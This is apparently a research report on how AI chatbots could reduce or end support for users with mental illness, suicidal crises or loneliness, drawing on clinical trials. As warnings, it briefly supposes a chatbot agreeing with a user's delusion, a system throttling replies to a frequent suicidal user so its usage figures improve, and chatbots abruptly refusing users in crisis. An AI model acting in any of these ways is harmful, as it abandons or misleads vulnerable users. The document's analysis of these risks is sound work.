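Critical Time Intervention lasts nine months, but its benefits continue after it ends. The programme helps people with severe mental illness who are leaving a shelter, hospital or other institution and are at risk of becoming homeless. A single caseworker, who typically has 10 to 15 clients, guides each person through three phases of about three months each (Social Programs That Work, *Critical Time Intervention*, 2017).

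The caseworker ideally gets to know the client before the move. In the first phase, transition to the community, the caseworker visits the client at home, meets the people and services who will provide support, and settles conflicts between them. In the second phase, the try-out, those people and services take the lead. The caseworker meets the client less often and steps in only if the support is inadequate or there is a crisis. The last phase, transfer of care, completes the handover and sets up a plan for longer-term goals, such as finding work or getting back in touch with family.

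Susser, Valencia and colleagues (1997), in *Preventing recurrent homelessness among mentally ill men*, tested the programme with 96 men leaving a New York shelter. Over 18 months, men in the programme averaged 30 nights homeless, and men who had only the usual services averaged 91. The difference did not shrink after the caseworkers left at nine months, unlike in Madison.

A second New York trial followed 150 men and women who had been in psychiatric hospital and had a history of homelessness. Among the 117 people with complete records, three of the 58 in the programme were homeless at some point in the last 18 weeks, compared with 11 of the 59 who had only the usual services. The programme group's odds of homelessness were about a fifth of the other group's, but this estimate is based on only 14 people who were homeless in that period. Over the full 18 months, the programme group spent 1,812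 nights homeless and the other group 2,403, according to *A comprehensive review of prioritised interventions to improve the health and wellbeing*.

Tomita and Herman (2012), in *The impact of critical time intervention in reducing psychiatric rehospitalization*, found that the programme's clients in this trial were also less likely to be back in psychiatric hospital at the end of the follow-up. Their estimate is so imprecise that the true benefit could be anywhere from negligible to very large. The evidence on housing is stronger. *Supporting Vulnerable People During Challenging Transitions* reports that five of the six studies that measured housing found a benefit.

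In the second New York trial, the timing of the handover also seemed to matter. Caseworkers were supposed to meet each client at least three times before the client left the residence, but did so with only 55 percent. The researchers estimated that the programme worked better for clients who had those early meetings. They suggested that the missed meetings explain why the benefit took longer to appear than in the first trial.

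### Ending support and transferring it

The Madison staff also put patients in touch with other services and reduced their own support gradually, but this was evidently not enough. They did almost everything themselves until the last few months, when they began moving patients into existing services. In Critical Time Intervention, by contrast, local services and family took the lead after about three months, and the caseworker then had six months to notice where the new arrangement was failing and repair it.

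Clients of Critical Time Intervention also had the usual services, both during the program and after the caseworker left. They lost only the person whose job was to make sure the rest of their support worked, so "nine months of support" is a misleading description of what they received.

The outcomes also differ, and housing may last better than an improvement in symptoms. The gain that lasted after the programme ended was competitive employment in Madison and life outside an institution in Denmark. A tenancy or a job can continue after the person who arranged it has gone, but reassurance has to come from someone each time. This pattern comes from only a few outcomes in very different groups, but it suggests that a service should check what clients still have after it leaves, as well as how they feel on the last day.

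Neither New York trial kept a group of clients with their caseworkers for longer than nine months, so neither shows that ending support then was as good as continuing it. For people with severe mental illness, the best-supported planned ending is a handover to other support that is already working. An ending that relies on the person's own skills has the weakest case, because it is close to what the Madison founders tried.

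### When the ending itself is painful

People with borderline personality disorder often have intense emotions, unstable relationships and a strong fear of abandonment, and even a planned farewell from a therapist can feel like rejection. This might suggest that they need longer treatment.

McMain and colleagues tested that idea with dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to tolerate distress and manage strong emotions without harming themselves. In 2022 they reported that six months of the therapy was no worse than twelve by more than a margin set in advance. The main measure was how often people harmed themselves.

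A patient may therefore dread the end of therapy, and grieve when it comes, without being worse off in the long run than one who had twice as much therapy. A chatbot should not treat a user's distress when support is tapered as proof that the taper is wrong or that the user is unhealthily dependent.

Everyone in the trial received a structured course that taught skills, and everyone knew it would end. The trial compared two end dates and had no open-ended group, so it provides little evidence about support without an end date. Like the trials of cognitive therapy, it is also a poor guide to support that helps mainly by providing company.

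### What an AI agent can hand over

An AI agent can hand over information fairly easily. With the user's permission, it could write a summary of what has helped, list the changes that came before earlier episodes, find a local service and perhaps book the appointment. It could also remind the user about the appointment and follow up afterwards to ask how it went. If the appointment fell through, the agent could resume its previous level of support.

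A chatbot has little control over whether anyone else takes responsibility for supporting the user. Staff who delivered Critical Time Intervention told interviewers that it depends on three relationships, according to *Interventions to improve discharge from acute adult mental health inpatient care*. These are between the caseworker and the client, between the caseworker and the client's main source of support, and between the client and that source of support. A chatbot has at most a relationship with the user. It usually doesn't know the user's sister or nurse, and neither of them has agreed to take over its role. It can't be there in person while a client and his landlord settle an argument, and it learns that the new support has failed only if the user says so.

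Some of the support a chatbot provides may have no equivalent elsewhere. If a man with schizophrenia talks to a chatbot at three in the morning because the voices are worse at night, a clinic that opens at nine can't take over that conversation. His clinic could still treat the voices, and a crisis line could take an urgent call. But if the chatbot reports a completed handover because he now has a monthly appointment, it is treating two very different kinds of support as the same.

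An agent could borrow the try-out phase. It would keep talking to the user at the usual rate until the other support had begun, then do less while checking whether that support was still working. A referral or a single appointment would not count as a handover. Where no suitable service exists, the agent would not reduce its support. This approach is untested with chatbots, and the New York results came from trained people who could make home visits.

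### When continuing is also a risk

Continuing the conversation may itself be dangerous for someone with psychosis. Suppose a woman believes her neighbours are recording her, and she asks a chatbot whether the clicking in her wall could be a microphone. A chatbot inclined to agree with its users might accept the premise, explain how hidden microphones work and suggest where to look for more. Each answer would add detail to her delusion. If her family and friends have started to disagree with her, she may also end up discussing it only with the chatbot.

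The trials of longer treatment provide no evidence on this risk, because they in effect compared two groups of mental health professionals. A specialised team can see how someone is living, speak to relatives and adjust medication, and its members should know not to join in with a delusion. Five years with such a team did Danish patients no measurable harm, but that is no reason to think five years with a chatbot would be equally safe.

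Withdrawing support would not necessarily be safer. The woman might take the chatbot's silence as proof that her neighbours had interfered with it too, and she would lose a contact that could have encouraged her to see a doctor. It is probably better to change the kind of support before deciding how much to give. The chatbot could acknowledge that she is frightened without agreeing that anyone is recording her, stop helping her search for devices, and try to involve a clinician or a person she trusts. Reducing contact on the planned schedule would not take into account that she is becoming ill.

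## Does continued contact protect people after a suicidal crisis?

People are especially likely to die by suicide in the first weeks after they leave psychiatric care. *Suicide Rates After Discharge From Psychiatric Facilities* (Chung, Ryan and colleagues, 2017) combined 100 studies of discharged patients. In the first three months, the suicide rate was 1,132 per 100,000 person-years, roughly 100 times the global rate. That is an annual rate, so over three months it amounts to about 280 deaths per 100,000 people discharged, or one in 350.

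The risk is even higher in the first days. Among Finns who had been in hospital for depression, Psychiatric News (2024) reports a rate of 6,062 in the first three days and 3,884 over the rest of the first week. People admitted because they are suicidal are also at higher risk than other patients. Their rate was 2,078 in the studies that Chung and colleagues pooled, according to Healio's *Suicide risk highest within 3 months of psychiatric discharge* (2017). People treated outside psychiatric settings are at risk too. *Meta-analysis of suicide rates among people discharged from non-psychiatric settings*, by Wang, Swaraj and colleagues, found a rate of 483 among people who had gone to an emergency department or general ward with suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

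Researchers do not fully understand why the risk is so concentrated. Discharged patients are more severely ill than most people, but they also go home to whatever troubled them before, without staff nearby and often without further care. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that only 35 percent of patients attend a follow-up appointment within a week of leaving hospital, and 55 percent within a month.

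Clinicians also struggle to tell which patients are in most danger. Berge, Fröding Saric and colleagues (2026), in *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge*, examined the records of 140 people in Sweden who died by suicide within three months of discharge, half of them within 32 days. Doctors had recorded a raised risk for only 35 of the 140 at their last assessment in hospital, though this judgement was missing from another 30 records. Older people died sooner, but previous attempts and recorded suicidal thoughts had no clear link with how soon a person died. The study can't show who was at risk because everyone in it had died, but Berge and colleagues think it safer to follow up every patient than to pick out a few.

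A chatbot has even less information and may not know that a user has been in hospital. If she comes back sounding calmer than before, a system that reduces support as mood improves could do so in the month when her risk of suicide is highest.

### Letters that asked for nothing

*A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) describes the first experiment on continued contact, which used letters sent by post. Between 1969 and 1974, researchers in San Francisco identified 3,005 people who had been admitted to nine psychiatric units for depression or a suicidal state. Of these, 843 had refused further treatment or dropped out of it within 30 days. The researchers randomly assigned 389 of the 843 to receive letters and 454 to receive no further contact.

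Each letter came from the staff member who had interviewed that patient in hospital, usually for several hours. The letters were short and individually typed. The sender said they hoped things were going well and invited a reply if the patient felt like writing one. If the patient wrote back, the sender answered in the next letter. The letters came monthly for four months, every two months for the next eight, and every three months for four years, making 24 in all.

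After two years, about 1.7 percent of the people who received letters had died by suicide (roughly 7 deaths), compared with 3.6 percent of the others (roughly 16). The difference was statistically significant only on a test for benefit but not for harm. Over the full five years, there were 15 deaths and 21, a difference that chance could explain. The two groups' rates continued to converge after the letters stopped, and by the fourteenth year they no longer differed.

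Motto and Bostrom think the protection weakened as the letters became less frequent and disappeared after they ended. But most suicides in the group without letters came in the first two years, so the effect may also have shrunk because there were fewer suicides to prevent later on. There were too few deaths to tell these explanations apart. The researchers didn't compare this schedule with one that stayed monthly, and they name that as an open question.

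About a quarter of the people who got letters wrote back to say they were glad to get them. One explained that someone cared "even if my family did kick me out". Eleven asked for the letters to stop, and the researchers stopped sending them.

### Postcards, phone calls and veterans' letters

Few later trials have shown an effect on deaths. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center (2022) counts only two randomised trials that reduced them, the San Francisco trial and a World Health Organization trial (Fleischmann and colleagues, 2008). The WHO trial enrolled 1,867 people seen in emergency departments in low- and middle-income countries after a suicide attempt. Half received a one-hour information session and nine follow-up contacts, and fewer of them died by suicide than in the group given usual care. However, Homan and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias, and usual care may have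 been very limited in those places.

Trials of postcards have had mixed results. In Australia, Carter and colleagues sent eight cards over a year to people treated in hospital for self-harm. The cards did not clearly reduce the share of people who harmed themselves again, but those who did had fewer repeat episodes. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from crisis postcards in a trial of 761 people, and a Japanese trial that combined cards with phone calls also found none. In a French trial, a single phone call one month after discharge seemed to reduce further attempts, while a call at three months did not. This fits the idea that timing matters, though it is only one trial.

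Reviews that pool the trials have not settled the question. Milner, Carter and colleagues, in *Letters, green cards, telephone calls and postcards*, found the Australian pattern again across several trials, but judged the evidence too weak to recommend such contacts for widespread use. Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, in *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, reviewed only six trials similar to the San Francisco one and found fewer attempts at one year. A broader review, *Methods and efficacy of social support interventions in preventing suicide*, found about half as many suicides but no clear reduction in attempts.

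The most recent analysis, by Homan and colleagues, covers 36 trials of brief help after a suicide attempt. People who received the help had 28 percent lower odds of another attempt. When the researchers corrected for small, unfavourable trials that might have gone unpublished, the reduction shrank to 16 percent and could have been due to chance. Suicidal thoughts eased slightly, but the effect faded with time. Nearly half of the trials tested short courses of therapy, so the result is weak evidence about letters alone. The review also excluded people over 65, although older people in the Swedish study had died soonest.

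The largest study of letters is the most discouraging. The US Department of Veterans Affairs mailed nine cards over a year to veterans who had contacted its crisis line. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024) compared 87,926 mailings with 139,576 earlier cases in which veterans received no cards. In the following year, 7.7 percent of the veterans who got cards attempted suicide, compared with 7.8 percent of those who got none. A later analysis of 186,514 callers also found no link between the letters and deaths or suicidal behaviour, according to MDedge's *What Effect Can a ‘Caring Message’ Intervention Have?*.

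| Evidence | Suicide deaths | Attempts or self-harm | Suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motto and Bostrom | Fewer for two years, no clear difference over five | No result | No result |
| Milner and colleagues | No clear difference | Fewer episodes per person, no clear drop in the share who repeated | No result |
| Skopp and colleagues | Inconclusive | Fewer attempts at one year | No result |
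| *Methods and efficacy of social support interventions in preventing suicide* | Fewer | No clear difference | No result |
| Homan and colleagues | No pooled result | Fewer attempts, but uncertain after correction | Slightly reduced |
| Reger and colleagues | No clear difference in deaths from all causes | No difference | No result |

The researchers in the veterans' study randomised who signed the cards, a clinician or a fellow veteran, but not who received them, and most of the veterans without cards had called before the pandemic. The cards also came from strangers, whereas the San Francisco patients heard from someone who had once listened to them for hours. That difference may explain why the San Francisco letters seemed to save lives and the veterans' cards did not, and it gives reason to doubt that automated messages would help. But the San Francisco result could also have been due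 to chance. If the true death rate over three months is one in 350, a trial would need tens of thousands of participants to reliably detect that letters had halved it.

### Safety plans with follow-up calls

A safety plan is a short list that a patient and a clinician write together. It sets out the patient's warning signs, things that have helped before, and people and services to contact if those don't work. In 2018, Stanley and colleagues reported on emergency departments for US veterans that had combined these plans with phone calls after discharge. On the calls, staff asked about suicidal thoughts, reviewed the plan and encouraged the patient to attend outpatient care.

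Over six months, these patients were less likely to show suicidal behaviour than patients at comparable departments without the programme, and more likely to attend an outpatient mental health appointment. Stanley and colleagues did not assign patients at random, so the departments or their patients may have differed in other ways. They also could not separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls, so a designer who gives users a plan without following up can't assume the same results.

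### How could so little contact help?

Motto and Bostrom believed the San Francisco letters worked by making people feel connected to someone, which they thought required the sender to write first and want nothing in return. The letters taught no coping skills, and they could hardly have served to monitor patients, since months passed between them and most patients never wrote back. *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention*, the plan for a recent trial, applies the same principle through brief messages of unconditional concern sent over one or two years.

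Letters may also have made it easier for people to return to care. Patients in San Francisco, or their families, sometimes turned to the research staff because they were too embarrassed to approach a clinic or did not know how. Reger and colleagues report that veterans who received cards were more likely to use mental health services afterwards, but this finding depends on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, 71 percent of the veterans with cards had an outpatient mental health visit within the year, compared with 75 percent of those without.

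If the early benefit in San Francisco was real, eight letters in the first year were enough to produce it. Like the trial of weekly, fortnightly and monthly therapy sessions, this suggests that contact can be infrequent as long as it continues. According to Penn State's summary of research on caring contacts, the benefits faded in some studies once the contacts ended. The same happened in some trials of treatment. In a trial of problem-solving therapy described by Motto and Bostrom, patients made fewer repeat attempts for six months after the therapy ended, but had lost the advantage by a year.

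### Withholding care from people who call often

Serenity Integrated Mentoring, a programme that began on the Isle of Wight, treated frequent contact as the problem. It paired police officers with mental health staff to work with people who repeatedly called emergency services or went to hospital in distress. Many mental health trusts in England adopted it, and supporters pointed to falls in calls and visits.

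In 2021 the StopSIM Coalition, a group of patients and their allies, campaigned against the programme. They objected that its care plans could lead ambulance crews and emergency departments to turn suicidal people away, and that officers could threaten patients with prosecution for calling. If so, a fall in calls would not show that anyone had recovered, because people who expect refusal or prosecution may stop calling while feeling just as suicidal.

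NHS England asked trusts to review their use of the programme. In March 2023 Tim Kendall, its national clinical director for mental health, told them to end police involvement in planned, non-emergency mental health care. He also told them to stop using sanctions, withholding care, and discriminating against people who self-harm or use services heavily.

An AI system could make the same mistake without any police involvement. Suppose a man messages a chatbot at midnight five nights a week to say he can't go on. A system meant to prevent dependence might classify him as an excessive user and make its replies shorter or slower. If he sent fewer messages by the second week, the developer's figures would improve, but the company wouldn't know whether he was better.

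### Chatbots and users in crisis

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 700 million weekly users Ni and Yang cite, that is just over a million people. OpenAI based the estimate on its own analysis of conversations, and a weekly total doesn't show whether the same people return the next week or what happened to them.

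Ni and Yang describe chatbots that seem warm and attentive, then suddenly switch to a scripted refusal and a helpline number when they detect such a user. They think this sudden change can itself do harm by leaving the user feeling rejected or ashamed and less willing to look for help elsewhere. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm".

The argument is plausible, but it rests on anecdotal accounts from users, including a translated social media post, and on an analogy with therapists who abandon their clients. Nobody knows how often the harm occurs or how severe it is. Some of the distress must come from the crisis that triggered the refusal. Ni founded a company that works on AI and mental health, although the article promotes no product.

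As an alternative, Ni and Yang propose that the chatbot explain its limits before any crisis arises. In a crisis, it would acknowledge the user's distress, say plainly which topics it can't continue with, offer a choice of next steps, such as planning a call to a helpline, and tell the user they can come back. Ni and Yang concede that this could prolong a dangerous conversation and call for randomised trials to find out whether it does.

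Joe Braidwood reached a much bleaker conclusion, writing that for someone in crisis, AI is "Not just inadequate. Dangerous." He founded Yara, an AI therapy app, with the clinical psychologist Richard Stott, and they closed it in November 2025. Lazzaro (2025), in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, reports that Yara had only a few thousand users and that, as far as Braidwood knew, nothing alarming had happened to any of them. His fears came from events elsewhere, including the suicide of a 16-year-old whose parents blame ChatGPT, a charge OpenAI denies. Yara had also run out of money in July. Braidwood's decision shows how a cautious developer weighed the risk, but it adds no data on how large that risk is.

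One reason Braidwood gave Lazzaro bears directly on follow-up. He said the models behind these systems are poor at observing a person over time, and so miss small signs that build up. Yara had tried to cope by switching between a mode for emotional support and one for getting people to human help quickly. Braidwood said a chatbot had to stop acting as a therapist and push the person towards health, but even he did not think it should simply fall silent.

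The two sides agree that a chatbot should not handle a suicidal crisis alone and that a bare refusal is a poor way to end the conversation, but they differ over how much more the chatbot should say. The letters never mentioned the crisis, which suggests another option. A chatbot could refuse to act as a crisis counsellor, help the user reach a person, and still send a short message the next morning. It would need a way to act on the reply, though, because a cheerful acknowledgement would be worse than no message if the user said he never rang the helpline and felt worse.

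Little research covers that next morning. Ni and Yang observe that safety research mostly checks whether a system refuses, and rarely how. A system could pass such a check, and comply with a law requiring it to refer users to crisis services, without ever asking users whether they got help. Research on human care does not fill the gap, since only one of the 36 trials that Homan and colleagues reviewed used digital technology.

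### Suspending and resuming a taper

When a user discloses suicidal intent, a recent attempt, or a recent discharge from care after either, an agent should suspend any planned reduction in support. It should keep contact as frequent as before, but change the content as safety requires. This recommendation is based more on the size of the danger than on proof that contact prevents deaths. Waiting a few months to taper does little harm if the user turns out not to have needed the delay, provided that the conversations themselves are not harmful.

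No trial has tested when it is safe to resume. Three months is a reasonable minimum because the pooled suicide rate is highest during that period, and any new crisis should restart the three months. The risk remains raised for years, so waiting is not enough. The agent should also have asked directly about suicide in several check-ins over weeks, and the user should have said that the thoughts had passed or returned to a level they know how to manage. Silence, shorter messages or a better mood score would not replace those answers.

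Other support should also have started by then. The user should have attended appointments and expect to attend more, or have someone who knows about the crisis and has agreed to stay in touch. The user should also have a safety plan that they can find and have gone through again since leaving hospital. The user and any clinician involved should both have a say in the timing, and the user must always be free to end the contact, as eleven people in San Francisco did.

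When the taper resumes, the agent should space out its check-ins but continue some for at least two years, the period in which the San Francisco letters seemed to help. Some users will never meet these conditions. For example, a woman who becomes suicidal every couple of months would keep restarting the count, so the agent should drop the taper and plan for maintenance support.

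## Can temporary companionship leave isolated older people worse off?

Isolated older people may need company for the rest of their lives, even if they aren't ill. Many schemes offer it only for a time, through a volunteer who visits for a few months or a student who phones. People lose that company when the scheme ends, but it is harder to tell whether they end up worse off than if it had never started. If they do, that would be a reason for an AI service not to offer company that it plans to withdraw.

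### The student visitors

In 1976 the psychologist Richard Schulz published an experiment with 40 residents of a retirement home. He randomly assigned them to four groups, three of which had visits from college students. One group decided when the students came and how long they stayed. Another had no say in this but knew when to expect them. In the third group the students turned up at random times without warning, and the fourth group had no visitors.

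Residents who could control or predict the visits did better than the other two groups. Company alone can't explain this, because the residents with unannounced visitors had company too. Being able to look forward to the visits or arrange them seems to have mattered as well.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents up 24, 30 and 42 months after the experiment ended. In 1978 they reported no lasting benefit. The two groups that had gained had since declined steeply, while the other two had stayed fairly stable. One measure was a rating of zest for life from 1 (completely hopeless) to 9 (extremely enthusiastic), according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Schulz & Hartman-Hanusa (1978)*.

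A steep decline alone does not show harm. Suppose the visits raised a woman's zest for life from 5 to 7, and it fell back to 5 after the students left. She has lost the improvement, but she is no worse off than if they had never visited. If it fell to 3 while similar residents who never had visitors stayed at 5, the visits may have left her worse off. The lack of a lasting benefit is consistent with both cases.

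The experiment was also too small to be conclusive. In a group of about ten, two residents whose scores drop from 8 to 3 after a stroke or a fall lower the average by about one point. Some residents of a retirement home will die or become very ill within three and a half years regardless of who visits them. The experiment gives a reason to look for harm when companionship ends, but it is weak evidence of how often harm occurs or how serious it is.

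The psychologist Daniel Gilbert makes the result sound much worse in his popular book *Stumbling on Happiness*. In a passage that Goforth quotes in *The Passion for Control*, Gilbert writes that a disproportionate number of the residents who had controlled the visits were dead several months after the visits ended, and he blames the loss of control. But Schulz and Hanusa mention no excess deaths in their summary of the findings, and their first follow-up came after two years. In groups this small, one or two extra deaths could look disproportionate, so Gilbert's version deserves little weight.

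If control and predictability produced the early gains, they matter when a chatbot reduces its support. A user who can start a conversation at any hour has even more control than the residents who scheduled their visitors. A system that skips check-ins or answers late takes away that control along with some of the company. Moving from daily calls to calls every Monday and Thursday, with notice, would at least keep the contact predictable. However, Schulz did not test a gradual reduction, and his visitors were human.

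### Why the houseplant study turned out differently

Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, describe a nursing-home experiment that seemed to have the opposite long-term result. They suspected that residents were frail partly because they had almost nothing to decide. On one floor, the home's administrator told residents they were responsible for themselves and gave them choices to make and a plant each to look after. On another floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for residents, and staff looked after the plants.

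Residents on the first floor became more alert, more active and happier than those on the second. Eighteen months later, they still had better ratings from nurses and better results on measures of health.

One explanation for the contrast is that the change became part of the residents' own lives. The students' visits depended on the students, whereas the residents could go on making choices and watering their plants after the researchers had gone. That is plausible, but because the residents kept their plants, the experiment never tested what happens when help is withdrawn.

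The most famous result, on deaths, is much weaker than it first appeared. Over the 18 months, 7 of the 47 residents on the first floor died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second. The researchers had made an error in their statistical test and published a correction, quoted by Hall in *Hotels and houseplants*, in which they called the difference "only marginally significant" and asked for a more cautious interpretation. Green (2014), a psychologist who rechecked the numbers, puts the corrected probability at about 8 percent, which is the chance of seeing a gap this large if residents on both floors had been equally likely to die.

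Hall concludes that the programme had no true effect on deaths, which goes too far. Fifteen percent against 30 percent would be a large difference if it were real, and the study was simply too small to tell. James Coyne, a clinical psychologist writing for Science-Based Medicine, calls the effect "likely spurious". Few readers seem to have noticed the correction. Coyne found that other works had cited the original 848 times and the correction six times, according to McKnight's' *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*

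The other benefits are also uncertain, because the researchers assigned treatments to whole floors rather than individual residents. Hall points out that one floor might have had kinder staff, more sunlight or fitter people. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the researchers had picked floors with similar residents, but the entry lists happiness data for only 45 people and a non-response rate of 51 percent. A later study, *The effects of a control-enhancing intervention for nursing home residents* (2009), randomised individuals, but had only ten people in each group.

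This old work is useful to designers because it shows that people differed in what they had left after the support ended. A chatbot might help a man restart his weekly card game, which could carry on without it. If it instead talks to him every evening about the card games he used to play, he has nothing left from it when it stops. The Madison patients' jobs similarly outlasted the programme that found them.

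### Four weeks of phone calls

The strongest recent trial of companionship is reported in Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues' *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness* (2021). In the summer of 2020, they recruited 240 clients of a Texas Meals on Wheels charity, which delivers food to people at home, and randomly assigned half to four weeks of phone calls and half to no calls. Most participants were women and more than half lived alone. The average age was 69, although I.M. Matters' *Phone calls ease isolation during COVID-19* (2022) reports a range from 27 to 101.

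The callers were 16 young people aged 17 to 23 with about two hours of training. They had no script and learned no therapy techniques. Their job was to let the other person choose the topic and ask questions about it. Calls lasted about ten minutes. Maninder Kahlon told I.M. Matters that callers had succeeded if, after four weeks, they could name the person's likes and dislikes.

| Average score | Calls, before and after | No calls, before and after | Clear difference? |
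|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (UCLA scale, 3 to 9) | 6.5 to 5.2 | 6.5 to 6.3 | Yes |
| Loneliness (De Jong scale, 0 to 6) | 2.4 to 2.2 | 2.5 to 2.5 | No |
| Depression | 6.3 to 4.8 | 6.2 to 6.3 | Yes |
| Anxiety | 5.9 to 4.1 | 5.8 to 6.0 | Yes |
| Social network (higher is better) | 12.6 to 11.9 | 13.1 to 13.0 | No |

These are good results for so little training. Kahlon and colleagues suggest that the two loneliness scales gave different results because the UCLA scale is more about feelings and the De Jong scale is more about how people judge their relationships. People knew whether they were getting calls, which may have influenced their answers. The comparison group had no contact for four weeks.

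The participants felt less lonely, but their social networks were no larger. Anyone who had relied on the calls for company would therefore have had nobody new to turn to afterwards. The callers also told the charity's staff about 34 concerns over matters such as safety, food or money, and this monitoring stops when the calls end.

The trial can't show whether the gains lasted, because the researchers took their final measurements 29 to 35 days after the first ones, when the calls had only just finished. Mad in America's *Empathic Phone Calls Reduce Depression and Anxiety in Older Adults* notes the same limit. Kahlon and colleagues describe the programme as a model of continual support rather than a course that people complete, and contact falls from its initial level only if the person wants it to.

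After a first week with calls on five days, participants could choose anywhere from two to five calls a week. Seventy of the 120 stayed at five, and 27 chose two. Letting people choose is better than a fixed taper, because those who want fewer calls can have them without reducing anyone else's. But participants were choosing for only three more weeks, and might have chosen differently for a year.

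Smaller studies suggest that friendly contact doesn't always help, and that what people talk about may matter. In a 1988 experiment, listed in the World Database of Happiness as *Study Haight (1988)*, some older people had six one-hour visits in which they went through their memories with an attentive listener. Others had six visits of small talk about the weather, television and their health. After eight weeks, happiness on a 20-point scale had risen by 3.4 points in the first group, fallen by 0.9 in the second, and risen by 1.1 among people who had no visits. The groups had only 16 to 19 members each.

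*A Hope Intervention Compared to Friendly Visitors* tested a month-long programme meant to give depressed nursing-home residents more hope, using friendly visits as a comparison. Depression unexpectedly fell more among the residents who had the visits, although that fall narrowly missed statistical significance. An AI companion that chats pleasantly may therefore help some lonely people and do nothing for others, and a designer should find out whom it helps before considering how to withdraw it.

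### When nursing homes stopped visits

In the spring of 2020 many governments banned visitors from nursing homes to keep out COVID-19, so large numbers of older people lost company at once. Levere, Rowan and Wysocki (2020) tracked long-stay residents week by week and subtracted the usual seasonal changes, which they estimated from the three previous years. The share of residents with depressive symptoms rose by 6 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. The share with substantial unplanned weight loss more than doubled, also rising by 6 points. Residents became more incontinent, and their thinking got worse.

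Infection does not fully explain the weight loss. About 10 percent of the residents who caught the virus had lost a lot of weight in any given week, but so had about 7.5 percent of those who did not. Levere and colleagues think that loneliness and isolation played an important part. But the bans also stopped relatives from helping at mealtimes and coincided with other disruptions, such as fewer shared activities and overstretched staff, so the study can't isolate the effect of losing company.

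*The impact of protective measures against COVID-19 on the wellbeing of residents*, a review of research on the restrictions, describes interviews with residents in Israel. They mostly understood why the rules existed but felt they had lost control over their own lives, a detail that recalls the student visitors. They welcomed reopening because they could see their families again.

*From wave to wave* surveyed 64 Dutch nursing homes in the autumn of 2020, months after the ban had ended, and found that more than a third still had some restrictions in place. A service that plans to restore support if a taper goes badly should expect a similar delay, during which a frail person can lose weight or strength that is hard to regain.

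A family visit means far more to most people than a conversation with a chatbot, so these figures are weak evidence of how much harm withdrawing a chatbot would do. They also come from people who lost lasting relationships, not a temporary companion. But they show how quickly very old people can deteriorate when their circumstances change. A taper with check-ins every three months could miss this decline.

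### Losses that a skill cannot repair

A widow can learn to cope with grief, as many people do without help, but coping won't bring back the person she ate breakfast with for fifty years. If she also can't walk to the bus stop, advice to join a club may be useless to her, however well she understands it.

An older user's social network is likely to shrink. *Successful Aging* cites research in which the average network fell from 13 people at age 70 to seven at age 90. Seven is still a fair number, though some people have nobody. This decline is a problem for a plan that assumes other support will grow as the chatbot does less.

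Dementia undermines the plan more directly. To cope alone, a person has to remember the skill, notice when to use it and carry out the steps. People with mild dementia can often learn a simple routine through repetition, but the illness gets worse, and a routine they can manage now may be beyond them eight months later. A taper that expects progress would then reduce support as their need for it grew. The reanalysis of late-life depression therapy, in which patients with weaker cognition seemed to gain most from monthly sessions, is consistent with this.

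Advance notice, which protects other users from an abrupt ending, may fail for someone with dementia. A man could agree on Tuesday to fewer calls and forget by Friday. When the phone doesn't ring, he may worry that something has happened to the caller. Someone close to him would need to take part in the decision and watch how he reacts.

An AI companion may not suit people with dementia. *Involve Residents to Ensure Person-Centered Nursing Home Care During Crises*, which describes the reopening of Dutch nursing homes, reports that in-person visits were much more valuable than video calls to residents with dementia or hearing loss. A voice from a device may have the same drawback. Kahlon and colleagues excluded people with cognitive impairment, so their results don't show whether phone calls would help this group.

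Age alone is a bad reason to rule out fading. Plenty of people in their eighties learn new skills and make new friends, and a woman who was widowed last winter may want a companion for six months and then be glad to have her evenings back. Langer and Rodin were right to worry that doing everything for old people can make them passive. The better reasons to rule out fading are that the person has no one else, can't get out to meet anyone, or can no longer learn and remember.

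### Companion robots in New York

New York State has placed 900 ElliQ robots in older people's homes and given out more than 40,000 robot pets, and about 300 people are waiting for an ElliQ, according to CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely*. ElliQ is a small tabletop robot that talks with its owner, plays memory games, leads exercises and helps book medical appointments by video.

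Georgeann Krell, 78, got her companion device around the time her husband died in 2025, and she talks to it about losing him. When it offers a hug, hearts appear on its screen. She told CBS News that it does not replace family and friends, and that "You have to make sure you know she's a machine." Dorothy Perry, 97 and also widowed, has a battery-powered dog called Buttons. She likes its bark partly because people outside think she has a real dog.

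Both women clearly enjoy their companions, and neither is learning a skill that would let her do without one. Krell's grief may ease, but she will still be without her husband at the table, so a schedule that removed the robot as she improved would be hard to justify.

How much the devices help is much less clear. CBS News reports a "95% reduction in loneliness and isolation" among users but doesn't say how it was measured or whether there was a control group. If the figure comes from a survey of users, it may mean that 95 percent of respondents said they felt less lonely, not that loneliness fell by 95 percent. People who disliked the robot may also have returned it before anyone asked them, and some of the newly bereaved would have felt better after a few months anyway.

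Research on chatbots for older people often measures whether they would use one, which doesn't show whether it helps them. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) describes a study in Singapore in which 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried Ami Chat, a voice companion that runs on a large language model. They were keener to use it if its replies felt genuine and the conversation felt like one with a friend, but less keen if they found it more human-like.

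People who rated their own health as worse had a stronger intention to use the companion, which the study linked mainly to lower satisfaction with life and trouble concentrating. If people act on these intentions, such companions will attract many of those with the most to lose when one stops.

A discontinuation trial among people who already have a companion would provide better evidence about the effects of fading, especially if it also counted visits from other people before and after the companionship ended.

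### Could the device drive out human visitors?

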